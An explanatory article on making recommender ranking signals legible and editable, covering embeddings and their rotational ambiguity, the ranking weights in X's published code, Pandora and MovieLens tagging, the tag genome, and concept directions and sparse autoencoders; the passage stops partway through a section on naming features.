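# Making recommender ranking signals readable and editable by users

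## What a ranking signal is and why people cannot read it

A recommender selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or songs, for each user. Instagram's Explore tab and the For You feed on X are two widely used examples. Both compute a score for every item under consideration and show the highest-scoring items first. A ranking signal is any quantity used to compute this score. It can be a direct measurement, such as the seconds a person spent on a video, or a number learned by a machine-learning model during training, with no name or unit.

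A modern recommender stores most of what it has inferred about a person's tastes as unnamed numbers, which the person can neither check nor correct. Researchers and platforms have tried several ways of turning these numbers into words that a user can read and edit. Judging those attempts requires knowing what the numbers are and at what point they affect the feed.

### From a request to a feed

When someone opens Instagram's Explore page, the system has to pick a screenful of posts from a catalogue too large to examine closely. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated June 2026) describes three stages. The first, retrieval, gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos using several methods at once. One method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of many users, without describing the items. If people who liked the same posts as this user also liked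 another post, that post becomes a candidate. Early-stage ranking then compares features of the user with features of each candidate and keeps 100. Late-stage ranking uses a more complex neural network to estimate how likely the user is to like or save each of those 100, and orders the grid by those estimates.

X uses a similar funnel. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the company's August 2026 code, the system collects a few thousand posts, selects 50 after scoring and shows 35. A post that retrieval leaves out never reaches ranking, however high it would have scored. Companies can also change the stages separately. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October 2026 X announced a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, and a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a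 post.

Meta lists more than thirty predictions that the Explore models make, with the main inputs to each. The inputs include the time a user has spent on an author's posts, the number of posts the user has recently liked, the accounts the user follows, and how many other people watched over 95% of a video. The models estimate whether the user will like, comment, reshare, follow the author, leave a reel within three seconds, or press "Not Interested". Ranking also depends on the item's content. X, for instance, runs a separate service that sorts posts into categories and converts them into numbers for other parts of the system.

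Anyone can read Meta's list, but none of the inputs on it names a subject. A count of recent likes does not show a user whether the system has inferred an interest in cooking or in prank videos. The system makes that inference in embeddings, between the inputs and the outputs.

### Embeddings and the dot product

An embedding is a list of learned numbers that places a user or an item in a space where similar things lie close together. In the README (the explanatory file) that accompanies its code, X (2026) describes a common arrangement, the two-tower model. One network turns the user's features and past engagement into an embedding, and another does the same for every post. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot product with the user's. To compute a dot product, multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results:

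u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

In a simple example with two numbers per embedding, the user is (0.9, 0.4). A cooking video at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76. A prank video at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54, and a cooking prank at (0.7, 0.6) scores 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87, so the cooking prank ranks first. These scores don't establish that the first number means "cooking" and the second "pranks", or that this person likes cooking a lot and pranks a little.

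Rotating every vector by 90 degrees turns each (x, y) into (−y, x). The user becomes (−0.4, 0.9) and the cooking video becomes (−0.1, 0.8), so their score is still 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The other scores do not change either. But anyone who still read the first number as "cooking" would now conclude that the user dislikes cooking.

A quarter turn only swaps the axes and flips a sign, so one could rescue the labels by moving them too. A turn of 45 degrees is less forgiving:

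| | Original | Rotated 90° | Rotated 45° (rounded) | Score in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | (0.9, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0.35, 0.92) | |
| Cooking video | (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.8) | (0.49, 0.64) | 0.76 |
| Prank video | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.2) | (−0.49, 0.78) | 0.54 |
| Cooking prank | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.7) | (0.07, 0.92) | 0.87 |

In the 45-degree version, the first number measures something like "cooking minus pranks" and the second "cooking plus pranks". Nobody would choose those as categories, but they produce the same feed. This is because a rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so (Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v for any two vectors in any number of dimensions. Infinitely many sets of coordinates therefore produce the same ranking. If training rewards only good scores, it does not favor the one set that a person could read.

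This argument applies only to the axes, and an embedding can still hold readable information. Cooking still corresponds to a direction in the rotated space, because that direction turns with everything else, and methods such as sparse autoencoders look for such directions. The argument is also exact only if the system uses the vectors solely to compute dot products. A ranking network with further layers may treat some axes differently from others, though this does not tie any axis to a word. Designers can also build meaning into the axes. SimClusters, an embedding that Twitter used in its 2023 system, places users and tweets in a space of communities, and Bachini explains that a cluster of influential users anchors each community. A person who looked up those accounts could at least guess what a given coordinate was about.

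Real embeddings are much longer than two numbers. Even the miniature model that X released in May 2026 uses 256. JOPR notes that X combines a learned embedding of the viewer with the viewer's recent interactions, so the numbers shift as the person uses the app and no user has one fixed list. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said that ranking models are not legible to people, and the arithmetic above is a large part of the reason.

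### Hand-written and learned signals in X's code

Engineers still write some ranking signals by hand, and people can read those. X's published code is the best place to compare them with signals people cannot read, because the company released one version in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and several more in 2026.

In X's 2023 repository, *the algorithm*, the neural network that ranks candidate posts is called the "heavy ranker". It had about 48 million parameters and took in thousands of features. For every tweet it predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and the system multiplied each prediction by a weight that engineers had chosen, then added up the results. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author answers. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the Princeton computer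 scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that these weights were not in the code. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them there, so it had to publish them separately. It withheld the trained models, citing user privacy. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that key parameters and feature sets were also missing.

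One hand-written rule was visible in the code. It multiplied the scores of paying Twitter Blue subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, since a score's effect on reach depends on the user, the tweet and the feedback between them. So people may be able to read a signal without knowing its effect.

In January 2026 X published a new system and claimed in the README to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". X kept the sentence in the May README. It had replaced the features that engineers had defined for judging relevance with a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, which works from the sequence of things the user has liked, replied to and shared. The formula for the final score stayed much the same. It multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight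 and adds up the results.

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that the 2023 system added up real likes and shares, and that only the new one uses predictions. Narayanan's description of the 2023 formula contradicts this, and it is safer to rely on because he sets out the calculation step by step. By his account, both systems use predictions, but the newer one has far less that a person can read in the steps before them.

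X at first kept back the 2026 weights "for security reasons". It published them on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The expanded code was about 10 to 15 times larger than the previous release, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

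According to JOPR's reading, the August model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. After adding up the weighted predictions, the system applies more hand-written rules. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score. X's sentence about hand-engineered features therefore applies only to the inputs of the relevance model, and the system still uses many hand-set numbers outside that model.

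Suppose the model gives a stranger's post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report. Ignoring its other predictions, the weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0468 = 0.0532, which the discount for strangers lowers to about 0.04. People can inspect every weight in this calculation but not the three probabilities, which contain everything specific to this viewer.

People misread even the published weights. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not a count of past actions, so a rare action needs a large weight to have much effect. After the August release, a claim circulated that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which overlooks this, as does a similar comparison in Antipov's headline. The weights also change. Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that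 the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December.

A more serious difficulty is that a readable name can hide what a model has learned. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, calls X's reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", because angry replies led to more of the same content. The label "probability of a reply" was accurate, but users could not have learned from it, or from the weights, that the posts likely to draw replies were often infuriating. Bier's remedy was to boost the predictor for posts by friends. He described the boost as 15 times, but if JOPR describes the same change, the published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, making the weight four times as large.

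John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions at X are moving into neural networks that the company's own engineers do not understand. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that political preferences once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model. Readers cannot tell from the code alone whether this is true.

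### Legible and steerable

Publishing a feed's code and weights will not by itself give a person control if the system's profile of that person stays hidden. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026), a paper on an editable list of interests that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook, separates two properties that such control requires. A profile is legible when its entries are in ordinary language and let people judge whether the system's inferences match their interests. A recommender is steerable through that profile when an accepted edit persists, the serving system uses it, and controlled changes to that path measurably alter what the system later delivers.

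The toy example shows how a system can have either property alone. Suppose an app displays the line "You like cooking", and the user deletes it. If the ranker keeps using (0.9, 0.4), the three videos still score 0.76, 0.54 and 0.87, so the user could read the profile but editing it had no effect. X has a similar feature, a pilot page called Under the Hood. The page, as Kumari describes it, lets users check and download the labels that may limit the visibility of their posts, but looking up a label does not remove it.

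Suppose the user had two unlabeled sliders instead of the sentence, one for each number. Moving the first from 0.9 to 0.1 would change the scores to 0.12 for the cooking video, 0.38 for the prank and 0.31 for the cooking prank. The order would change completely, and the user would have no idea what the slider stood for. The "Not Interested" button is similar. Meta states that the system will try to filter out similar content, but the user never learns what counted as similar. Guo and colleagues likewise object that reactions to single items can influence later predictions without revealing what lasting preference the system inferred or whether a correction persisted.

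Guo and colleagues' definition of legibility compares the profile with the person, so a profile can meet it without accurately describing what the ranker uses. For example, someone may agree that they like cooking while the ranker scores videos on a mixture of cooking, short clips and loud music. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their interest layer does not make the system's entire hidden state visible.

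Any method that describes ranking signals in words therefore needs two tests. The first checks whether the label describes the signal, by comparing the items that fit the label with the items on which the signal is high. The second checks whether editing the signal changes the ranking, by making the edit, holding everything else fixed and comparing the feeds. X's reply weight passes the second test, since turning it up or down changes what people see, but its label left out the anger that the signal also picked up.

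## Tags and attributes assigned by people

The coordinates of an embedding have no names because no person chose them. The oldest solution is to have people describe the items in words, then rank the items by those descriptions. A tag such as "cooking" keeps its meaning however the system uses it, and a user can ask for more or less of it. But someone has to examine the items and write the tags, and services have given that work to paid experts, volunteers and the people who make the items.

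### Paid experts

Pandora, an American internet radio service, runs the best-known expert scheme, the Music Genome Project. Pandora's founder recounts in *Written Direct Testimony of Timothy Westergren* that he hired a musicologist, Nolan Gasser, to help him list traits for pop and rock. They later refined the list into five, called "genomes": pop and rock, jazz, hip-hop and electronica, world music, and classical. Each contains hundreds of traits of instrumentation, tempo, form, melody, harmony and lyrics.

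An analyst listens to a song and scores each trait, usually from 1 to 5. Design Observer gives some of the questions: how far melody dominates "Hey Jude", how joyful the lyrics are, how busy Stan Getz's solo is on "These Foolish Things". According to Pandora's *About The Music Genome Project*, the typical analyst has a four-year degree in music theory, composition or performance and intensive training in the method. The team also reviews some songs twice to check the quality of the scores, according to Scholars' Lab.

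Scoring songs by hand takes a long time. The Outline's *Sound show* reports 12 to 15 minutes per song. Michelle Alexander, a senior analyst quoted in Inside the Arts' *World's Best Job*, estimates from ten minutes for a new-age piano solo to half an hour for Frank Zappa. According to Boing Boing (2014), Pandora then had about 25 analysts, who scored up to 450 traits per song. Newser's *How Pandora Picks Your 'Favorite' Songs* (2014) reports that together they analysed 10,000 songs a month, a rate at which a catalogue of 30 million would take 250 years. Pandora says it has analysed 2.2 million songs in 20 years, but its catalogue is in the tens of millions, so most of the songs it can play have no human scores.

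The analysts' work gives Pandora a full description of a song that nobody has played yet, which collaborative filtering cannot provide. IEEE Spectrum's *How Machine Learning Is Reinventing the Way We Discover Music* describes a Pandora algorithm that combines the analysts' attributes with listeners' preferences.

The Brooklyn Rail's *FEATURE CREEPS* (2014) objects that the list of things that might make someone want to replay a song is effectively infinite. If so, a listener could find all 450 scores legible and accurate and still love the song for a reason they don't cover.

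Netflix has used a similar arrangement for film and television. It has paid people to watch titles and tag details such as plot, tone and setting, and has combined these tags into narrow genres. Watching a film takes far longer than listening to a song, but the work is feasible for a service with thousands of titles rather than tens of millions.

### Volunteers and creators

Users of MovieLens, a film recommender run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, rate films and can also tag them. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) divides the tags into genres ("horror"), plot elements ("alien invasion"), opinions ("over the top") and facts ("based on a book").

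The site doesn't pay for tags, but people tag much less than they rate. The larger dataset in *Who Tags What?* (2012) has 10 million ratings and 100,000 tagging actions, or one for every hundred ratings. A later version, in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Memes and Application to Massive Movie Data* (2019), has 20 million ratings and 465,000 tags on 27,000 films. That is about 17 tags per film, whereas a Pandora analyst fills in hundreds of scores per song.

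On Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit archive of fan fiction, authors tag their stories in whatever words they like. Volunteers called tag wranglers then connect the variants, so that a reader who filters for one phrasing also finds stories tagged with the others. AO3 (2026) wrote in January that wranglers also sort and organise tags, and map other archives' tags onto its own. According to an AO3 recruitment notice that July, they choose which tags appear in the filters and in auto-complete. *How OTW Volunteers Keep AO3 Running* reports that wranglers cannot change what an author wrote, and that at least one translates Chinese tags so that colleagues can link them to English ones.

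Tag wrangling on AO3 takes a lot of unpaid work. Increment's *A frontend of our own* puts the site's volunteers at about 600, a large portion of whom work on tag wrangling. One wrangler told AO3 that they do at least one session of a few hours or more each week. One AO3 newsletter lists two supervisors and 18 wranglers among the volunteers who had left.

Hashtags don't need volunteers because creators add them when posting. This takes seconds, costs the platform nothing, and means new items have tags from the start. Creators know what is in their own videos, but they also have a reason to spam, since a popular tag may attract viewers even if it is irrelevant. The site's design also affects how relevant the tags are. YouTube did little to encourage tagging, and many of its tags were irrelevant. On Viddler, another video-sharing site, tags were the only way to categorise videos, and users entered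 a higher proportion of relevant tags, though some were still poor.

### How the tag genome fills in the gaps

A missing tag does not show that a film lacks an attribute. If no volunteer has tagged a film "violent", the film may be gentle, or nobody may have bothered to tag it. *DOCENT* (2021) treats this ambiguity as the main difficulty in using MovieLens tags as evidence, along with films tagged both "funny" and "not funny". Tags also don't record degree, so they can't show which of two violent films is more violent.

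In 2012 Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl proposed the tag genome to solve both problems. It gives every film a relevance score from 0 to 1 for every tag on a common list. The GroupLens dataset covers 9,734 films and 1,128 tags, or about 11 million scores. Each film is represented by a list of 1,128 numbers, much like an embedding, except that every position has a name. Researchers have since reused the tags for purposes such as naming features they find inside trained recommenders.

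People supplied only a small part of this table. Vig and his co-authors asked MovieLens users to rate how strongly a given tag applied to a film they had seen, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem* (Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius, 2021) analyses the 58,903 answers, of which 7,740 were "not sure". The other 51,163 covered 40,013 film-tag pairs, or about one for every 270 cells in the published table. A model trained on these ratings filled in the rest.

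For each pair of film and tag, the model starts from eight numbers computed from what users have already contributed. Suppose nobody has tagged a gangster film "violent". One input records that absence, and another measures how closely the film's other tags resemble "violent". Three come from reviews: how often the word occurs as written, how often it occurs after a program strips word endings, and how close the reviews' overall vocabulary is to the tag. Two come from ratings: the film's average, and how similar its ratings are to those of films that have the tag. The eighth comes from a separate regression, which uses the other inputs to make a preliminary estimate of whether users would apply the tag.

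A further regression then learns which combinations of these numbers go with high or low survey answers. It is a multilevel model, meaning that the relationship can differ from tag to tag, while tags with few answers borrow from the pattern in the others. Once fitted, it can score the pairs that nobody rated. Converting a survey rating r to the 0-to-1 scale takes one line:

relevance = (r − 1) / 4

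A middle value of 3 therefore becomes 0.5. The gangster film lacks the tag, but it can still get a high score if its reviews often use the word "violent" and its ratings resemble those of other violent films.

Kotkov and colleagues tested the method on survey answers held back from training. Its average error was 0.833 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.451 for always guessing the average answer. Their neural network, which used the same inputs plus the identity of the tag, reduced the error only to 0.811. An error of 0.833 is about 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a film at 0.6 for "violent" may not be more violent than one at 0.5. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, found a stranger mistake, the tag "serial killer" on *The Social Network*, a film about the founding of Facebook.

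### A film like this one, but less violent

Vig used the scores in Movie Tuner, a feature he added to MovieLens in July 2010, while the method was still in development. *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (Vig, 2010) shows the page for *Pulp Fiction*, which lists five tags (action, classic, surreal, nonlinear and disturbing), each with a bar for the film's score and a choice of "less" or "more". The system picks either the tags most relevant to the film or those that best divide the films near it. Users can also type in any of the other 1,500 or so tags then on the site, and can lock one request while adding another, such as less violence and more action.

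To be a good answer, the new film must be notably less violent than the old one but still resemble it. Vig remarks that someone who starts from *Pulp Fiction* and asks for less violence will probably not be happy with *The Sound of Music*.

A simple rule that combines the two conditions is to multiply the drop in violence by the similarity of the films:

score = (violence of the starting film − violence of the candidate) × similarity

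This rule and the figures below are illustrations and don't come from MovieLens. Similarity here is 1 minus the average gap between the two films on the other three tags.

| | Violent | Crime | Nonlinear | Witty | Drop in violence | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting film | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | | | |
| Near-copy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Crime comedy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
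| Family musical | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The crime comedy differs from the starting film by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 on the other tags, an average of 0.13, so its similarity is 0.87. Multiplying this by its 0.5 drop in violence gives a score of 0.43, which ranks it first. The near-copy ranks last because it is hardly less violent than the starting film.

The musical still looks too high. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) argues that asking for something less violent than a very violent film should probably not bring up films with no violence. One remedy is to cap the reward for a drop in violence. If every drop above 0.4 counts as 0.4, the crime comedy scores 0.35 and the musical 0.12. A designer could choose the cap using data from the same paper, for which people compared films with a reference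 film and sorted them into "less", "about the same" and "more". About a third of the films ended up in the middle group.

Movie Tuner's design nearly guarantees that it passes the second test in the previous section, because it ranks films on the same scores it displays. A request for less violence therefore changes the results. But each request starts from a film rather than from the system's profile of the viewer. Vig left correcting that profile to future work, giving the example of Fred, who rated many zombie films highly because he saw them as a child but no longer cares for them.

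In the first three weeks, 1,600 people viewed Movie Tuner, and 700 made a total of 7,000 requests. The full field trial lasted seven weeks and had 2,531 users. People were evidently willing to try it, but the number of requests does not show whether they found better films.

### Coverage and new items

Popular films attract more tags than obscure ones, but even popular films have few tags that many people apply. Balog and colleagues took the 300 most-rated films in one MovieLens dataset and 100 of its most frequent tags. Only 238 of the films had tags from at least 50 users. The researchers counted a tag as clearly applying to a film if at least 15% of the film's taggers had used it. They found no such films for 18 of the 100 tags, and an average of fewer than six for each of the other 82.

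The tag genome helps most with missing tags, since it gives a film a score for "violent" even if no one has tagged it with that word. However, in a dataset of 27,000 films, only 10,380 had scores for the full set of tags.

New films are harder to score because all eight inputs depend on tags, reviews or ratings, which a film has none of on the day it comes out. People who describe items directly can do so before there is any audience. A Pandora analyst can score a new song within about half an hour, and a creator can add hashtags while posting. Automatic tagging from the item itself or its description also avoids the wait. Zhou (2016), in *Bag-of-Concepts as a Movie Genome and Representation*, tried an early form of this with 449,562 plot summaries and no ratings or tags. A program grouped related words into 100 clusters to use in place of tags. About half of the clusters Zhou examined had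 a recognisable theme, such as medicine or government, but one consisted of third-person verbs. Zhou judged the result less readable than the tag genome, whose vocabulary came from people describing films.

### Different words and different opinions

People also choose different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, studied the words that came to mind for objects in five areas of computer use and found far more variety than designers had allowed for. In their 1983 forerunner to that study, quoted on Durusau's blog about indexing, two random people used the same word for an object only 10 to 20% of the time. If one person's tag is the only route to an item, most searches by other people will miss it. Durusau also quotes their finding that storing many alternative words for each object raised success rates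 three- to fivefold. AO3's wranglers build lists of alternative words by hand.

The learned scores can help identify synonymous tags. "Fighting" and "fight scenes" are separate tags, but they have similar scores across thousands of films, so either will lead to much the same results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Memes and Application to Massive Movie Data* used this similarity to find and merge synonyms without looking at the words themselves. *Generation Meets Recommendation* (2018) merged similar tags and dropped uninformative ones such as "good" and "bad", cutting the list from 1,128 tags to 450.

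A fixed list of tags doesn't help when a user's word is not on it. Balog and colleagues took 60 descriptions that people had used in recorded conversations about films and found only 47% of them in the tag genome. They also point out that tagging sites often suggest popular tags to keep the vocabulary consistent, which encourages people to use the same word for different meanings.

People may apply the same tag differently. Kotkov and colleagues examined the 5,942 film-tag pairs that more than one person had rated. The standard deviation of ratings on a five-point scale averaged 0.71 points for factual tags, such as "courtroom" and "dogs", and 0.87 for tags that express an opinion, such as "bad acting". (The paper's conclusion reverses this result, apparently by mistake.) The gap is smaller than one might expect because people also disagree about factual tags when they forget scenes or use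 the scale differently.

Balog and colleagues measured whether two people put the same films in the same order, which is closer to what Movie Tuner needs. On their scale, "violent" scores 0.946 and "overrated" scores 0.766. Most pairs of films had only two raters, and the formula gives 0.5 even when those raters order the pair in opposite ways, so raters who tossed coins would average about 0.75. People therefore agree on which film is more overrated barely more often than chance, while they agree on which is more violent roughly nine times in ten.

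The tag genome gives each film one score per tag for all users, so it cannot reflect disagreement about whether a tag applies. It can answer a request for a "less violent" film for most people, but not a request for a "less overrated" one. In an earlier experiment, Vig explained recommendations with tags, as in "*Fargo* is quirky, and Maria likes quirky films". The system inferred Maria's taste from her ratings of films with that tag. Users preferred subjective tags such as "funny" and "poignant" to factual ones. Over 80% called the explanations good for films they had seen, but they were judging the film and the tag, which does not establish that the recommender chose the film because of the tag.

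### Spam and upkeep

A false tag does less damage in the genome than in a plain tag search. Adding "comedy" to a horror film changes only some of the inputs, and other people's reviews and ratings can outweigh it. This protection depends on the other contributions being honest. The tags and ratings come from MovieLens volunteers, who have little to gain by mislabelling a film, and the reviews come from IMDb, a separate film website. A creator whose income depends on views would have a reason to plant words that support the false tag in reviews too. Bad tags may also spread. In *Nurturing Tagging Communities*, Sen (2009) studied how the influences on one person's choice of tags can shape the whole community's vocabulary.

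People also have to keep the vocabulary up to date, and the learned scores save little of that work. The genome in the later MovieLens 25M dataset has 1,129 tags, one more than GroupLens first published. If a word becomes popular after the list is fixed, it has no scores until someone adds it and runs the model again, even if viewers often use it in reviews. AO3 accepts new tags as authors invent them, and its volunteer wranglers work out where each one belongs.

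## Readable directions inside a trained recommender

A recommender that learns only from ratings, plays and clicks may place violent films near one another in its embedding space without ever receiving the word "violent", because people who like one of them often like the others. Some direction in that space then leads towards more violent films, and people can use it even though the individual coordinates mean nothing.

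Researchers can start with a word and fit a direction to it, called a concept activation vector, or they can use a sparse autoencoder to find directions and then name them. Neither method changes the original recommender. Designers can also build a model around named concepts from the start, but *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that early models restricted in this way often predicted less accurately.

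### Fitting a direction to a word

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in 2018. Using pictures with and without stripes, they could check whether a network had learned to represent stripes, then measure how much stripes affected its answer "zebra". *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) applied the first of these steps to films.

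The researchers trained a recommender on MovieLens ratings alone and used the tags only afterwards. For "violent", the positive examples are films that a user tagged with the word, and the negative examples are films that the same user tagged only with other words. The researchers excluded users who had never used "violent", since a missing tag from them is little evidence that a film isn't violent. They then fitted a vector g whose dot product with a film's embedding is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones.

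People have different thresholds for calling a film violent, so the better version of the method compares films within each user's own tags. If a user tagged film a "violent" and did not use the word for film b, the penalty for that pair is

log(1 + e^−(g · a − g · b))

The penalty is small when g scores item a well above item b. Two users can disagree about how violent a film must be to get the tag and still agree on which of two films is more violent.

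The researchers fitted directions for only 164 common tags, because more than 28,000 of the 30,745 tags in the data described fewer than ten films each. To test a direction, they counted how many pairs it put in the right order among tags they had held back. The directions ordered 80.3% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate analysis of 13 tags, "sci-fi" reached 90.5% and "funny" 77.5%.

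Göpfert and colleagues also made up a tag for films released in odd-numbered years. Hardly anyone chooses films that way, so a recommender should not learn a direction for it, and the fitted direction got only 50.5% of pairs right. They conclude that the method can identify the attributes that matter to people's preferences. However, a failed fit does not prove that an attribute is irrelevant to taste. With a simpler fitting method, a "comedy" tag copied from the films' genre lists scored 52.1%, close to the odd-year tag's 51.9%, although many people care whether a film is a comedy.

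### One word with several meanings

One person may use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry political satire, and a single direction would fall somewhere between the two. Göpfert and colleagues therefore sort users into groups. They fit one direction per group, move each user to the group whose direction best explains that user's tags, and repeat until the groups stop changing, which took at most five rounds. They add groups as long as the fit keeps improving noticeably.

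MovieLens does not record what people meant by a tag, so the researchers created an ambiguous one. They replaced "family", "friendship" and "love story" with one tag, "relationship", and gave each user only one of the three meanings. A single direction ordered 63.4% of pairs correctly, and separate directions for the user groups ordered 84.0% correctly. The same procedure raised the odd-year tag, which has no second meaning, from 50.5% to 59.3%, so part of such a gain comes from the extra freedom to fit the data.

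A harder test used the film comparisons that Balog and colleagues had collected from human raters. Agreement is scored from −1 to 1, and 0.2 means that a direction agrees with the raters in about 60% of comparisons, with clear differences counting double. Directions fitted to MovieLens tags scored 0.199. Allowing a tag to have several meanings raised this to 0.388, although the researchers assigned each rater to a meaning using the same answers they then used for scoring. When they instead fitted single directions to the raters' comparisons and tested them on other raters, the score was 0.523. The embeddings evidently contained more information about these attributes than the directions fitted to tags had captured.

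### Moving the user along a direction

Once a direction has a name, the system can act on a request by shifting the user's embedding:

new user = old user + α × g

A positive α means more of the attribute and a negative α means less. In the earlier example, the cooking prank ranked first for the user at (0.9, 0.4), with a score of 0.87. If the fitted direction for "pranks" is (0, 1) and the user asks for fewer of them with α = −0.3, the user moves to (0.9, 0.1). The cooking video then scores 0.73, the cooking prank 0.69 and the prank video 0.27, so the cooking video ranks first.

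A straight direction can only express "more" or "less". With dot products, a user's predicted liking rises or falls steadily as films get more violent, so the model cannot represent someone who wants moderate violence and dislikes both extremes. Göpfert and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by fitting directions in an earlier layer of a neural recommender, before the last layers transform the space nonlinearly. Accuracy on the 164 tags rose only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

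The researchers tested requests on simulated users, who saw ten items at a time and could ask for more or less of a tag up to 25 times. Recommendations improved over successive requests. But in the MovieLens version, each simulated user's tastes came from the recommender's own embeddings, and each tag's meaning was defined by its fitted direction. The researchers acknowledge that this gave the system an advantage. The advantage was probably large, because the raters' score of 0.199 suggests that real people who asked for something "less cheesy" would often have had a different order of films in mind.

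### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

Finding a concept activation vector requires someone to choose the concept first. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. The recommender is a collaborative autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the list of everything a user has liked into an embedding, and its decoder expands the embedding into a score for every item. The sparse autoencoder sits between the two.

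The sparse autoencoder receives the user's embedding, y. It multiplies y by a learned matrix to get one raw value per feature, with two to eight times as many features as there are numbers in y. It then replaces negative values with 0, a step called ReLU, and applies the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(y − b) + c), k)

The result, z, is the user's sparse code. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from the few features that remain:

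ŷ = Vz + b

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that the following loss, added up over all users, is as small as possible:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and the second discourages very large activations. The recommender's own decoder then scores the items from ŷ instead of y. Each column of V is a direction in the original space, so the system represents a user as the sum of a few directions.

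For example, suppose four features have raw values of 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.4, and k is 3. The rule keeps the first three and sets the fourth to 0, so the code is (2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0).

The limit on active features also makes some axes better than others for training, which the dot product did not. The code (1, 0) uses one feature. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which uses two and is not allowed if k is 1. Training therefore favours axes on which a few features describe most users well. These axes often match something people can name, but the loss does not require it.

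### The accuracy that survives

Spišák and colleagues used two public datasets. They took 160,776 users from MovieLens and counted ratings of four stars or more as likes, which left 12.4 million likes. They took 571,355 listeners from the Million Song Dataset, with 33.6 million records of the songs they had played. They trained two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE, in three sizes on each dataset, and then trained 288 sparse autoencoders, 24 for each of the 12 resulting models. ELSA is a simple linear model that depends mainly on the angles between embeddings. MultVAE is a neural network that represents each user as a probability distribution, so the distances between embeddings matter too.

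The researchers tested on users the system had not seen in training, hiding a fifth of each user's items and checking whether the recommender ranked them near the top. On MovieLens, ELSA's embeddings had 1,024 numbers, but eight active features were enough to keep 87% of the original nDCG@20, which scores the first 20 recommendations and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. With 32 active features, the system kept 94% of nDCG@20 and 95% of Recall@20, the share of hidden items that appear in the top 20. Changing the loss to compare angles instead of distances raised both figures to 97%.

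With k = 8, a person can look over all eight interests in a few seconds, but ranking quality drops by 13%. With k = 32, it drops by only 3 to 6%, depending on the loss function used in training, but the person has a much longer list to check.

MultVAE lost more accuracy at the same sparsity, and the loss based on angles broke its recommendations.

### Naming features with tags

After training, the features are identified only by number. To label them, Spišák and colleagues used the tags that MovieLens users had attached to films, leaving out any tag with fewer than 100 uses. They fed the encoders one film at a time, as though a user had liked only that film, and recorded which features became active. They then combined these activations with each film's tags to make a table with a row for every tag and a column for every feature.

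The largest numbers in such a table tend to belong to whatever is common, such as a popular tag or a feature that responds to nearly everything. The researchers corrected for this with TF-IDF, a weighting from text search that favours words which are frequent in one document and rare in the others:

weight = frequency of the word in the document × log(number of documents / number that contain the word)

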